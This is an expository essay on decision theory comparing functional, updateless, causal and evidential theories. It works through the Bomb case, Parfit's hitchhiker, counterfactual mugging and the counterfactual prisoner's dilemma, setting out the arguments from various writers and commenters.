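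Stuart Armstrong replied in a comment that the hitchhiker who pays the driver after the rescue also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, gave the example of a bet. A predictor offers two-to-one odds on a fair coin, so the agent wins $2 or loses $1. An agent who loses can refuse to pay, but the predictor pays a winning agent only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing, and so collects nothing after winning.

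Another commenter considered an innocent person questioned by the police. She would do best to say that she is innocent. But if she stays silent only when she is guilty, the police can infer her guilt from her silence, so she may want to stay silent in both cases. This example is more familiar than the others but a weaker test, because if she expects the police to question her again, she has an ordinary causal reason to keep them from learning what her silence means.

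These examples show that an agent can benefit from being disposed to violate the principle. MacAskill can accept this because he judges acts separately from dispositions and intends the principle to apply to acts.

The same commenter complained that Guaranteed Payoffs simply assumes CDT. That isn't quite true, since EDT also satisfies it. But the agent can apply the principle only after using her observations to rule out every state except one, and FDT denies that she should choose from that standpoint. The principle is therefore neutral between CDT and EDT, but not between theories that update and theories that don't.

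Guaranteed Payoffs can still serve as an objection to FDT. Any valid argument against a theory needs at least one premise that the theory's supporters reject, and many people find this principle more obvious than anything that supports FDT. But it can't persuade someone who already thinks the rescued hitchhiker should pay, unless Bomb makes her reconsider that judgement too.

Demski objected that the two sides disagree about what it means to maximise utility. A functional theorist can say that CDT and EDT fail in Bomb because they don't maximise expected utility from the prior standpoint. He thinks a version of FDT could accept Guaranteed Payoffs if the principle applied only when the agent was certain from that standpoint. It wouldn't then apply to Bomb, because the predictor's error rate makes the outcome uncertain before the agent sees what is in Left.

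He also thinks the theories disagree about what counts as the same decision problem. Suppose someone told the agent only that Left would kill her and Right would cost $100. Causal and evidential theorists would treat this as the same problem as Bomb, but a functional theorist would treat it as a radically different one. An agent following the functional theory would take Right, because no prediction would depend on her choice.

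Demski compares this with two standards in game theory for judging a player's strategy in a sequential game. Under the first, the best strategy is the one with the highest expected payoff from the start of the game. Under the second, the player must make the best choice at each later point, given that the game has reached it. In Demski's view, FDT meets the first standard in Bomb and CDT meets the second. His comparison shows that the recommendation to take Left doesn't rely on strange reasoning about impossible worlds. But game theorists use both standards, so it doesn't show which one the agent should follow once she has seen the bomb.

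### An almost impossible event

Heighn defends taking Left by arguing that people who would take it almost never find a bomb. Out of a trillion trillion such people, on average one burns to death, and the others take an empty box for free. Nearly all of the same number of people who would take Right find a bomb and pay $100.

Demski compares MacAskill's objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The bet was still a good one, even though she now knows the outcome. Vaniver compares the objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. We should judge the passengers by what they knew when they decided to board.

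Both analogies leave out the timing of the agent's choice, which matters to Bomb's critics. The gambler bets before the dice fall, and the passengers board before anything goes wrong, but the agent chooses after she has seen the bomb. If she takes Left, she is more like a passenger who sees that the plane is on fire and boards anyway because planes seldom catch fire. The analogies show that taking Left is a good policy to adopt before the prediction, but MacAskill is asking whether she should carry it out once she has seen the bomb. Vaniver grants that FDT's supporters need to justify counting more than the consequences of the act, and says the case for this hasn't been as compelling as it should be.

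In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who debated Heighn under the name omnizoid, argues that it doesn't matter how rare the situation is, because the agent is in it and knows exactly what each choice will do. Some functional theorists have told him that it is unfair to say she burns herself "for no benefit", since she benefits from having a procedure that outputs Left. He replies that the phrase is accurate because she knows, when she chooses, that taking Left won't benefit her.

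He also describes a case that avoids the defence based on rarity. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to forecast whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time and wakes the agent only if she forecasts that the agent would do it. Suppose that waking up is worth 1,000 to the agent and losing the leg costs her 100. A functional theorist calculates:

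- cut off the leg: 0.999 × (1,000 − 100) = 899.1
- keep it: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

She therefore cuts off her leg, thirty years after the predictor woke her. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is crazy, because she is already awake and nothing she does can make that more likely.

Of every thousand people who would cut off a leg, 999 wake up and face the choice, so Heighn can't reply that followers of FDT almost never end up in this agent's position. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the agent gives up a leg instead of money and has no driver to thank. A reader who would pay the driver only out of gratitude will keep the leg. But a reader who would burn $1,000 because a machine had rescued her after predicting that she would has to explain why losing a leg instead changes the answer, given that waking up is worth far more than the leg.

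Demski offers a more general reason for considering the other possible outcomes. He thinks every decision problem should be stated with a process that would predictably put agents in it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do in the whole process. In Bomb, the process includes the prediction, so taking Left does better. But someone could also search through every agent who had met the predictor and present the problem only to those with a bomb in Left. Agents who take Right would do better in that process. This requirement therefore leaves open when the process should begin, as in the blackmail case.

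A commenter on Heighn's defence went further and argued that the situation MacAskill describes need not be real. If the agent would take Left, the scene with the bomb almost never happens outside the predictor's forecast. The commenter compared the agent to a computer function that returns an answer for the input "green sky". The function has a definite answer for that input even if nobody ever runs it, and a predictor can work the answer out. Another commenter replied that if something is happening to an agent, it is real by definition.

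The comparison explains how an agent can have a definite response to a situation she never encounters, but it doesn't show that someone looking at a bomb should think it isn't there. Dxu's claim that a person holding a blackmail letter may be hypothetical has the same weakness.

She could more reasonably doubt what she has heard about the predictor. Several commenters on Heighn's and MacAskill's posts say they would question an error rate of one in a trillion trillion before they questioned the bomb. Even a little doubt can change what FDT recommends. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $1 billion, and that from the prior standpoint there is a one in a million chance that the predictor plants a bomb whatever the forecast. Taking Left then costs at least $1,000 on average, so an agent who follows FDT takes Right. In any realistic version of Bomb, FDT would probably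 recommend the same choice as its rivals. Schmied agrees that someone who met the bomb in real life should rethink her assumptions, but Bomb is a thought experiment that stipulates what the agent believes.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

MacAskill says that FDT requires the agent to take Left even though she knows she will burn to death. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that she doesn't know this, because she can't tell whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation. The simulated agent sees the same bomb and reads the same note. If it takes Left, nobody burns, and the real agent finds Left empty.

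The post supports this with another thought experiment. An agent wakes in a white room after a coin toss she did not see. A box in front of her contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. The room looks the same either way. The expected value of taking the box is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she should take it. It would make no sense to tell her what to do "if the coin landed tails", because she can't tell whether it did. According to the post, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he tells the agent in Bomb what to do given that the bomb is real.

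This reply requires the simulation to be conscious. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that it isn't, so he says he knows he is not the simulation. A commenter in the exchange with Dai suggested that the predictor might forecast accurately without simulating anyone, but noted the possible answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent would itself be conscious. Neal makes a related assumption about near-perfect predictors.

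Even if the simulation is conscious, the agent might have no reason to take Left, because she might care only about herself. Dai calls this selfishness "indexical", meaning that her values depend on which person she is. Such an agent would reason that if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real agent, taking Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right.

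Dai says that UDT can't give this answer, because a UDT agent assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as herself, so she has to care about her copies as much as herself. Dai thinks this gives critics a version of the Bomb argument "that actually works", at least for humans, whose values plausibly include this kind of selfishness. He doesn't think it counts against using UDT for an AI, because he sees no reason to build one with such values.

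Someone replied that even a selfish person would want, before she opened her eyes, to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment and that, given her values, taking Right was now rational. He didn't know how to reply to her unless someone could show that those values were mistaken.

Caring about the real agent isn't enough to justify taking Left either. Armstrong argues that if the simulated agent read the same note, someone who reads it should take Left because she is almost certainly the simulation. But she is almost certainly the simulation only if she would take Left. If she would take Right, the predictor plants a bomb and the real agent reads the note too, so she is as likely to be the real agent as the simulation.

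Suppose that an unselfish causal theorist expects to take Right. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation, in which case taking Left would save the real agent $100, and a 50% chance that she is the real agent, in which case taking Left would kill her. She takes Right. She would take Left only if she were already almost certain that she would take it, because then she would also be almost certain that she was the simulation. A functional theorist's choice doesn't depend on what she already expects to do, because she treats the simulation's choice and the real agent's choice as one output. But the argument for taking Left then rests on FDT, and the possibility that she is the simulation adds little to it.

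Another commenter on the 2025 post showed this by changing how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor analyses the agent's brain to deduce her choice, instead of running a simulation. The agent then has no reason to think she might be simulated. FDT still seems to recommend Left, because the forecast depends on her decision procedure. But Armstrong would take Right if the predictor hadn't simulated him. He compares this to waking up partway through the hitchhiker problem, after the driver has decided on the rescue. Someone who agrees with him is no longer defending FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, since the FDT agent they describe pays the driver after the rescue.

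### Readers who would still take Right

The 2026 essay by Bentham's Bulldog drew a reply from a reader who accepts the kind of decision theory popular on LessWrong but admitted that Bomb is a hard case for it. The reader thought it was wrong to describe FDT as retroactively changing the past, and believed that a deeper justification was available. The reader also complained that critics don't acknowledge how interesting the ideas behind FDT are. Bentham's Bulldog calls the theory "devoid of genuine content" because it lacks an account of how one algorithm's output bears on another's. That charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that FDT tells people to burn themselves to death, so Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT "supposedly" gives such verdicts.

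Schmied responded that an agent could take Left out of loyalty to a commitment, while agreeing with the critics that it is irrational as an isolated act. Some of his readers still would not take Left. One would give up a few hundred dollars or more to honour what an earlier self would have wanted, but would not burn to death for it, and accepted that this limit would make things worse overall.

Another reader found it easy to take one box in Newcomb's problem but wasn't sure about taking Left in Bomb, and suggested that the difference might come from uncertainty about which decision theory is correct. Someone who wrongly follows FDT loses only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem but loses her life in Bomb. Suppose that dying is as bad for her as losing $10 million, and that she weighs the stakes under each theory by her confidence in it. If FDT is right, taking Left is better by about $100, and if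 its rivals are right, taking Right is better by almost $10 million. She would take Left only if she were more than about 99.999% confident in FDT.

Whether stakes can be compared across decision theories in this way is controversial. If they can, someone who thinks FDT is very probably correct could still have good reason to take Right. She would then find a bomb in Left and pay the $100, because the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this choice.

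## A coin that has already landed

The full box, the rescue, the letter and the bomb all depended on what the agent would do about them, but the coin toss in counterfactual mugging does not depend on her choice. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines a visit from Omega, a predictor that never errs and never lies. Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it is therefore asking her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 after tails. She knew nothing about the game until now, and she will never meet Omega again. The question is whether she should pay.

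Vaniver's bet with a predictor on a fair coin had nearly the same structure, except that Vaniver's agent, unlike Nesov's, had agreed to take part.

### Before and after the toss

From a standpoint before the toss, the expected values are:

- pay if asked: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × −$100 = $4,950
- refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once she takes into account that the coin landed tails, they are:

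- pay: −$100
- refuse: $0

The first calculation can favour paying even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *r*, whether or not the agent would pay, paying is worth *r* × $5,000 − $50 and refusing is worth (1 − *r*) × $5,000. Paying is better whenever *r* is above 0.505, so Omega, like the driver in the desert, only needs to predict slightly better than a coin toss.

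The coin doesn't have to be physically random. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that Omega could know in advance how it would land, as long as the agent thought heads and tails equally likely before she heard the result. Another commenter added that Omega must decide whether to play without using what it knows about the coin. If it played only when it foresaw tails, nobody would ever collect $10,000, and someone who knew this would refuse to pay whether she reasoned from before or after hearing the result.

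According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. An agent who accepted this and paid might hope that another version of her was collecting the $10,000. In a postscript, Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches, so practically no version of her receives anything.

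### An observation that doesn't depend on the decision

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the term "observation counterfactual" for imagining what the world would be like if one had observed different facts. A functional theorist relied on such counterfactuals in the earlier cases, but there she had a reason to imagine a different observation. If her procedure had given a different output, she would probably have seen something else. With the coin, a different output leaves the chance of her observation unchanged:

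| What the agent observes | Chance of observing it if she gives FDT's answer | Chance if she gives the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| box B is full | 99% (leave the $1,000) | 1% |
| she has reached the city | 99% (pay the driver) | 1% |
| a blackmail letter has arrived, with an error rate of 0.09% | 0.09% (refuse) | 100% |
| Left holds a bomb | 10⁻²⁴ (take Left) | almost 100% |
| the coin has landed tails | 50% (pay Omega) | 50% |

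The hitchhiker who pays would probably have died in the desert if she had been disposed to refuse, so her disposition to pay has already benefited her. But the agent who pays Omega has gained nothing from her disposition to pay, and she knows that she never will.

The LessWrong Wiki describes this contrast with terms from the post *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In an "all-upside" case, an agent who doesn't update does better in the situation she is actually in. In a "mixed-upside" case, the benefits go to other versions of her that might have existed. The wiki classes Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker as all-upside and counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside.

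The blackmail letter and the bomb complicate this division. Someone who refuses to pay after the blackmailer has erred also gains nothing in the actual world. But she can say that her refusal made the letter very unlikely, and Heighn defends taking Left on similar grounds, since people who would take it almost never see a bomb. That defence isn't available for paying Omega, because half of all the people who would pay end up paying.

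### What each theory recommends

A causal theorist refuses to pay because the coin has landed and paying would have no good effects. An evidential theorist also refuses. She already knows how the coin landed, so paying would be evidence only that she was $100 poorer.

Timeless decision theory was Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. According to the LessWrong Wiki, its answer to counterfactual mugging is undefined, and in 2009 Yudkowsky listed the problem among those he couldn't solve with the theory. If the agent intervenes on the output of her algorithm but still updates on what she has learned, she refuses to pay. Her intervention changes what Omega would have predicted, but the prediction affects her only if the coin lands heads, and she already knows it landed tails.

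Yudkowsky has argued that she should pay if Omega makes such offers repeatedly, because paying improves her chance of getting $10,000 in the next round. The wiki suggests that a causal theorist would agree. This argument works only if paying now affects later predictions, and it can fail if she knows which offer will be the last. She would refuse that offer, and Omega would foresee this, so she would gain nothing by paying in the round before. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

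Under UDT, the agent compares whole policies using the probabilities she had before the toss. "Pay if asked" is worth $4,950 and "refuse if asked" is worth nothing, so she pays.

Formula 4 gives the same result. The agent intervenes on the output of her procedure for the input "Omega says the coin landed tails and asks for $100". Setting that output to "pay" changes both what she does after tails and what Omega predicts after heads. She still uses her probabilities from before the toss, so heads has probability 1/2, and the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing.

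The verdict changes if she forgets only the facts that depend on her decision, as *Operationalizing FDT* proposes for the hitchhiker. The coin flip doesn't depend on her decision, although Omega's prediction does, so she still knows that the coin landed tails and refuses to pay.

| Theory | Does heads keep its weight in the calculation? | Value of paying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | no | −$100 | refuse |
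| EDT | no | −$100 | refuse |
| Timeless decision theory, with updating and a single offer | no | −$100 | refuse |
| FDT, forgetting only downstream facts | no | −$100 | refuse |
| UDT | yes | $4,950 | pay |
| FDT by formula 4 | yes | $4,950 | pay |

Forgetting downstream facts and never updating gave the same answers about the box, the rescue, the letters and the bomb, but they give different answers here. Someone could therefore accept all of FDT's earlier verdicts and still keep her $100, on the principle that she should set aside an observation only if her own decision procedure helped bring it about.

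However, it is unclear how to apply that principle when something downstream of the decision reveals a fact that isn't. Suppose that after tails Omega approaches only people it expects to pay. Its request is then downstream of the agent's decision, but it is also how she learned that the coin landed tails. If she sets the request aside, she loses that evidence, gives heads and tails equal weight again and pays. If she can keep the result because the coin itself isn't downstream, she refuses. The hitchhiker faced the same uncertainty about facts she learned only by arriving in the city, but there it made little practical difference.

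### The case for refusing

In his description of the problem, Nesov gives the agent's reason for refusing. Paying seems absurd to her because the coin has already landed and she will never receive the $10,000. He asks whether giving up $100 for "only counterfactual benefit" can be an example of winning.

"Winning" refers to Yudkowsky's slogan that rationalists should win, which he used to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In his view, an agent shouldn't cling to a particular "ritual of cognition" when another would serve her better. The LessWrong Wiki notes that the slogan can also support refusing Omega. Nesov writes that only the agent's ritual of cognition stands between Omega and her money. If no form of reasoning is sacred, she can keep the $100.

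Someone who refuses can accept everything in the first calculation, including that she would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads, because she is the kind of person who refuses. She denies only that this matters now, so repeating that refusers miss out on $10,000 doesn't answer her.

That she would have bound herself to pay if she had known about the game doesn't show that she should pay now, either. According to the wiki, people generally agree that anyone who can commit in advance should do so. Nesov suggests signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she refuses Omega. After tails, even a causal theorist would then pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000. But Nesov's agent signed no contract. She can consistently hold that she should have committed herself but shouldn't pay now because she didn't, just as a lottery ticket can be worth its price before the draw but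 not after its number has lost.

In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, someone who takes one box, as though she had committed herself to it, will very probably get the million. But if she pays Omega after the coin lands tails in counterfactual mugging, as though she had committed herself to paying, she loses $100 and gains nothing.

Some commenters on Nesov's post tried to close this gap with a general rule. MBlume proposed that an agent should take any action her past self would have committed to, given perfect knowledge and her present preferences. MBlume then noticed that perfect knowledge would include how the coin was going to land, and a past self who knew that would never have committed to paying. The rule therefore has to give the past self knowledge of the game but not of the result. Another commenter asked why anyone should judge from that mixture of information when using the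 information the agent actually has is the most natural choice and also leaves her richer in the actual world.

### The case for paying

In the simplest argument for paying, the agent imagines that the coin landed heads. Omega tells her that it would have given her $10,000 but predicted that she would refuse to pay after tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. According to the commenter who made this argument, someone who wants to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation had better do it when the situation arises.

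Regret of this kind would justify bad bets unless it is weighted by probability. Another commenter reversed the sums, so that Omega offers $100 after heads to people who would hand over $10,000 after tails. An agent who missed the $100 would wish she were the kind of person who pays, but the bet has an expected value of −$4,950, so nobody should want it. Once regret is weighted by probability, the argument from regret is the same as the first calculation.

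In a more realistic example from the thread, a lottery promoter comes to the agent's street with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. The agent is out, so her neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on a ticket for her. It loses, and he asks her to repay him. The ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it, and several commenters would give him the money.

But they also noticed that the agent has to go on living beside Bob and wants him to do such favours again. The story also doesn't establish that Bob would have withheld the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. As with the driver in the desert, the intuition that she should pay may come from her debt to a friend.

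A third argument starts from a prediction, made by a commenter who worked on AI, that any agent who refuses to pay in such situations would modify itself to pay if it could. On this view, a good decision theory shouldn't need the modification, because an agent should always do what it would have committed to doing. A causal theorist fails this test. Before the toss she wants her later self to pay after tails, but after tails she refuses, although her preferences are the same and she has learned nothing that her plan didn't already cover. She has abandoned her plan, unlike someone who plans to go shopping unless the shop is closed and goes home when she finds it closed.

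The agent might also wonder whether she is the simulation Omega uses to make its prediction. Suppose Omega simulates her hearing "tails" only when the real coin has landed heads, since after tails it can just ask her. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, paying has a 50% chance of earning the real agent $10,000 and a 50% chance of costing her $100. Then even a causal decision theorist would pay, if she cares about the real agent.

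This argument works better than the corresponding one about the bomb, because these odds don't depend on what she already expects to choose. But it still requires a conscious simulation. One commenter suggested that Omega might only need to check which decision theory she follows, in which case anyone who hears "tails" is real.

Uncertainty about decision theory also favours paying, if stakes can be compared across theories. Paying is better by $4,950 if UDT is right and worse by $100 if its rivals are. Someone who weighted these stakes by her confidence in each theory would pay if she gave UDT more than about a 2% chance of being right. In the bomb case, the same method led her to reject FDT's advice unless she was almost certain of the theory. This gives a doubtful person a reason to pay, but it doesn't help settle which theory is true.

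### A predictor that rewards refusal

A commenter on Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, to challenge the claim that paying is the better disposition. No-mega asks for nothing, and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have refused Omega and nothing otherwise.

Let *p* be the probability that she meets No-mega and 1 − *p* the probability that she meets Omega. From a standpoint before she knows which she will meet, the expected values are:

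- pay Omega if asked: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
- refuse Omega if asked: *p* × $10,000

Paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, a policy of paying is worth $2,475, compared with $5,000 for refusing. Schwarz makes a similar point with Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem.

Other commenters replied that Omega has appeared, while No-mega is pure speculation. That is a good reason for an agent who updates to ignore No-mega. An updateless agent isn't supposed to use that reason, because Omega's appearance is an observation like any other. If she may take it into account, she needs to explain why she may not also take into account how the coin landed.

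She could answer that even before Omega appeared, she had no reason to expect a No-mega. One commenter also felt that No-mega was a cheat, and pointed out that one could just as well invent another predictor that pays the agent only when No-mega wouldn't. Both replies may be right, but they show that the $4,950 depends on evaluating the choice from a point after the agent learns about the game and before she learns the result. From a much earlier point, the value of paying depends on which predictors she thought she might meet. An updateless agent who came into existence after the toss, with the result already built into her prior, would refuse to pay.

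### Each theory's own standard

Expected value can't decide between the theories here because each theory has its own version of it, as Yudkowsky and Soares said of dominance. An evidential theorist calculates how best to act from a standpoint after tails, and finds that the theory to follow is EDT. An updateless theorist asks which policy does best on average over heads and tails, and finds that it is UDT. An average that gives the heads branch half the weight assumes that the branch is relevant, which the person who refuses denies. Restricting the calculation to tails assumes that the heads branch is irrelevant.

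Schmied describes the wider debate over FDT as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. A supporter of paying can try to resolve it by arguing that people usually use decision theory to guide choices they haven't yet faced. Someone reading about Omega hasn't just learned that the coin landed tails, and from the reader's standpoint a procedure that pays is worth more than one that refuses. The supporter can add that the possibility of heads is part of the problem. Without it, a stranger is just asking for $100, and every theory would refuse.

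This is a good argument for adopting, before meeting any Omega, a policy of paying. It is weaker when applied to the agent in Nesov's story, who had never considered the matter when the coin landed. She can agree that adopting the policy would have been wise and still ask why its value from an earlier standpoint should guide her now. A supporter can say that she ought to reason as she would have in advance, but that is the claim in dispute. A variant in which Omega makes the same request whichever way the coin lands is meant to settle the question without assuming either standpoint.

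### A card game without Omega

Demski and Garrabrant describe a game without a superhuman predictor that they consider equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a random card, either High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses *p*² dollars if it is Low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is High.

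Bob minimizes his expected loss by stating his true belief. If he believes the card is High with probability *b* and states *p*, his expected loss is (1 − *b*) × *p*² + *b* × (1 − *p*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *b*. Alice wants him to state as low a number as possible. They play only once, and Bob sits in another room where he can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

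Alice sees that her card is Low. If she shows it, Bob states a probability of zero and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she would hide either card, he states one half and she loses 25 cents.

But Bob can also work out what she would do with a High card. If she always showed a Low card, a hidden card would have to be High. He would then state a probability of one, and she would lose $1. Her four possible rules have these results when Bob knows which one she follows:

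| Alice's rule | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| hide Low, show High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| show both | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| hide both | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Before the deal, Alice would want to commit visibly to hiding her card, whichever it is. Once she sees a Low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents, just as paying Omega costs $100. The same rule would have saved her 75 cents if she had been dealt a High card, which corresponds to Omega's $10,000. Her decision doesn't affect which card she was dealt, just as it doesn't affect how the coin landed.

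The theories therefore divide as they did before. A causal theorist shows the Low card, and so does someone who forgets only downstream facts. According to *Is EDT correct*, a question posted on LessWrong, an evidential theorist also seems to show it, and so gets a higher payoff at the expense of her counterfactual selves. Under UDT or formula 4, Alice hides the card. The innocent suspect who stays silent so that silence won't be a sign of guilt follows the same policy.

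The problem arises only if Bob understands Alice in particular. If he knew only how people in general play, Alice's own rule wouldn't affect the number he stated. She could then show a Low card without making a hidden High card any more suspicious, and a functional theorist would show it too. Friends and regular opponents sometimes understand each other well enough for the problem to arise.

According to the LessWrong Wiki, Garrabrant prefers this game to Omega's because Omega seems to be trying to trick the agent, whereas Alice creates the situation herself by wanting to keep a secret. This removes suspicion of Omega's motives as a reason to dismiss the problem. But it doesn't give Alice a new reason to hide a Low card she has already seen. She will never play again, and showing it would save her 25 cents.

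Demski and Garrabrant count the ability to keep secrets as an advantage of UDT, but they also point out that the theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation she might face. Alice knows the rules before the deal, so she can work out which policy to commit to. A real agent is much smaller than the world she lives in and keeps thinking of possibilities she had never considered. Nesov's agent may never have considered the game before Omega arrives. If so, she had no earlier probabilities for it, and to calculate the $4,950 she has to work out afterwards what her earlier self would have thought.

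## The same request whichever way the coin lands

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent who always refuses to pay Omega ends up poorer than one who always pays, however the coin lands. Chris Leong, who writes on LessWrong, and cousin_it, a commenter there, devised the case independently. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks her for $100 either way. Omega then gives her $10,000 if it predicted that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Omega makes its prediction before she decides and is never wrong.

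She can follow any of four rules:

| Rule | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay after either | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| refuse after either | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| pay after heads, refuse after tails | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| refuse after heads, pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

The name comes from treating the agent who sees heads and the agent who sees tails as two players. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both pay than if both refuse.

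### The argument against holding the coin fixed

Leong had asked what was wrong with an agent who doesn't care about versions of herself that she knows don't exist. Such an agent refuses to pay in the one-sided case, where paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss but only costs her money after tails. Cousin_it answered with the two-sided game, where the same attitude seems to leave her with nothing after either result.

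Leong later stated her attitude as the principle that any fact an agent knows before she decides must hold in every hypothetical she considers. If she follows this principle and the coin lands tails, she considers only worlds with tails, concludes that paying would cost her $100, and refuses. She would reason the same way after heads, so Omega gives her nothing. In the one-sided case, refusing at least left her richer in the actual world. Here, people who always pay have $9,900 more than she does in the actual world, so Leong thinks the principle fails by its own standard. He concludes that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts.

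Cousin_it could not think of a game with the opposite result, in which the agent who ignores the other outcome is certain to get more. No such game exists if payoffs depend only on the agent's policy and the coin. A policy that gets more whether the coin lands heads or tails also gets more on average, so an updateless agent would already have chosen it.

### Whether the two responses vary together

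The argument compares an agent who always pays with one who always refuses. But an agent who has just seen tails is choosing only what to do after tails. Let *h* be the probability that she would have paid after heads. If *h* stays the same whatever she does now, her expected values are:

- pay: *h* × $10,000 − $100
- refuse: *h* × $10,000

Refusing is better by $100, and the same holds after heads. So the principle leads her to refuse only if she also assumes that her two responses can vary separately. Leong conceded this when a commenter pressed him.

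Suppose that *h* is higher if she pays than if she refuses. Paying is better whenever the difference is more than 0.01, because a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of $10,000 is worth $100. Paying can therefore be better even if the link between her responses is quite weak. She can also keep the coin at tails in every hypothetical, because the hypotheticals vary Omega's prediction, which she hasn't seen.

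An agent who doesn't update needs no link at all. If she uses her probabilities from before the toss and keeps *h* fixed, she also counts the $10,000 that paying after tails would earn her after heads:

- pay after tails: 0.5 × (*h* × $10,000 − $100) + 0.5 × ($10,000 − *h* × $100) = $4,950 + $4,950*h*
- refuse after tails: 0.5 × (*h* × $10,000) + 0.5 × (−*h* × $100) = $4,950*h*

Paying is better by $4,950 whatever *h* is, so a functional theorist who uses formula 4 pays after either result, even though she chooses only one act at a time.

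| | Responses vary together | Responses vary separately |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the coin's result as given | pay | refuse |
| She uses her probabilities from before the toss | pay | pay |

### What could link them

A link would most naturally come from the agent reasoning the same way after either result. Yudkowsky and Soares use this idea to explain why a functional theorist cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma. She treats her deliberation as reasoning she shares with her twin, so she asks how that reasoning should conclude. The commenter who pressed Leong imagined putting one twin in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls. The colour gives neither twin a reason to choose differently, and the coin's result seems just as irrelevant to whether the agent should pay.

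This doesn't follow from subjunctive dependence alone, because the same procedure can give different outputs for different inputs, as a calculator does for different sums. "The coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails" are different inputs to the agent's procedure, and formula 4 has a separate variable for each. Someone drawing the graph has to decide whether the two variables share a source, such as a step in the agent's reasoning that ignores which side came up.

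An evidential theorist pays and gets $9,900 if she thinks that paying now would be good evidence that she would also have paid after the other result. Her choice can still be evidence of what was predicted, unlike in the problem with a visible full box. A causal theorist refuses, since she can't affect a prediction that Omega has already made.

Choosing a policy also settles both responses together. Dai's first version of UDT chose only an output for the input received. The post *UDT1.01* quotes him as saying he had assumed this would produce the best overall strategy, because the theory accounted for logical correlations between different instances of the agent. He then found an apparent counterexample. His revised version, UDT1.1, which McAllister gives in symbols, chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs from the start.

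But choosing a policy doesn't help an agent who has already conditioned on tails. The policy that then looks best is "pay after heads, refuse after tails", which gives her $10,000. One of Leong's readers defended this policy, saying that the agent could refuse now and still be someone who would have paid after heads. Leong replied that if she conditions on the result when it is tails, she will also do so when it is heads, and then the opposite policy looks best. Omega will foresee that she would refuse after either result.

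Leong's reply is right about an agent who works out her policy again after each result. It doesn't apply to someone who habitually pays after heads and refuses after tails. If the coin lands tails, she has $100 more than someone who always pays. So always paying is better than always refusing in both outcomes, but it is not better than every other rule in both outcomes.

### Attempts to break the link

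An agent might respond differently if she could tell the actual toss from the one Omega imagines. One reader supposed that Omega predicts her behaviour with a crude simulation in which the coin visibly breaks the laws of physics. An agent who noticed this could pay only in the simulation, keeping her $100 in reality and still collecting the $10,000. To prevent this, another commenter suggested tossing the coin out of her sight.

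Leong also worried that an agent who knew she was a utility maximiser, and knew what such an agent would do, could rule out every choice except one. He therefore wanted her to set aside her knowledge of how she decides, but this would also remove her reason for thinking that she would respond the same way to heads and tails. He later accepted that she could know her responses would match without yet knowing whether she would pay or refuse. That is enough for her to compare paying in both cases with refusing in both.

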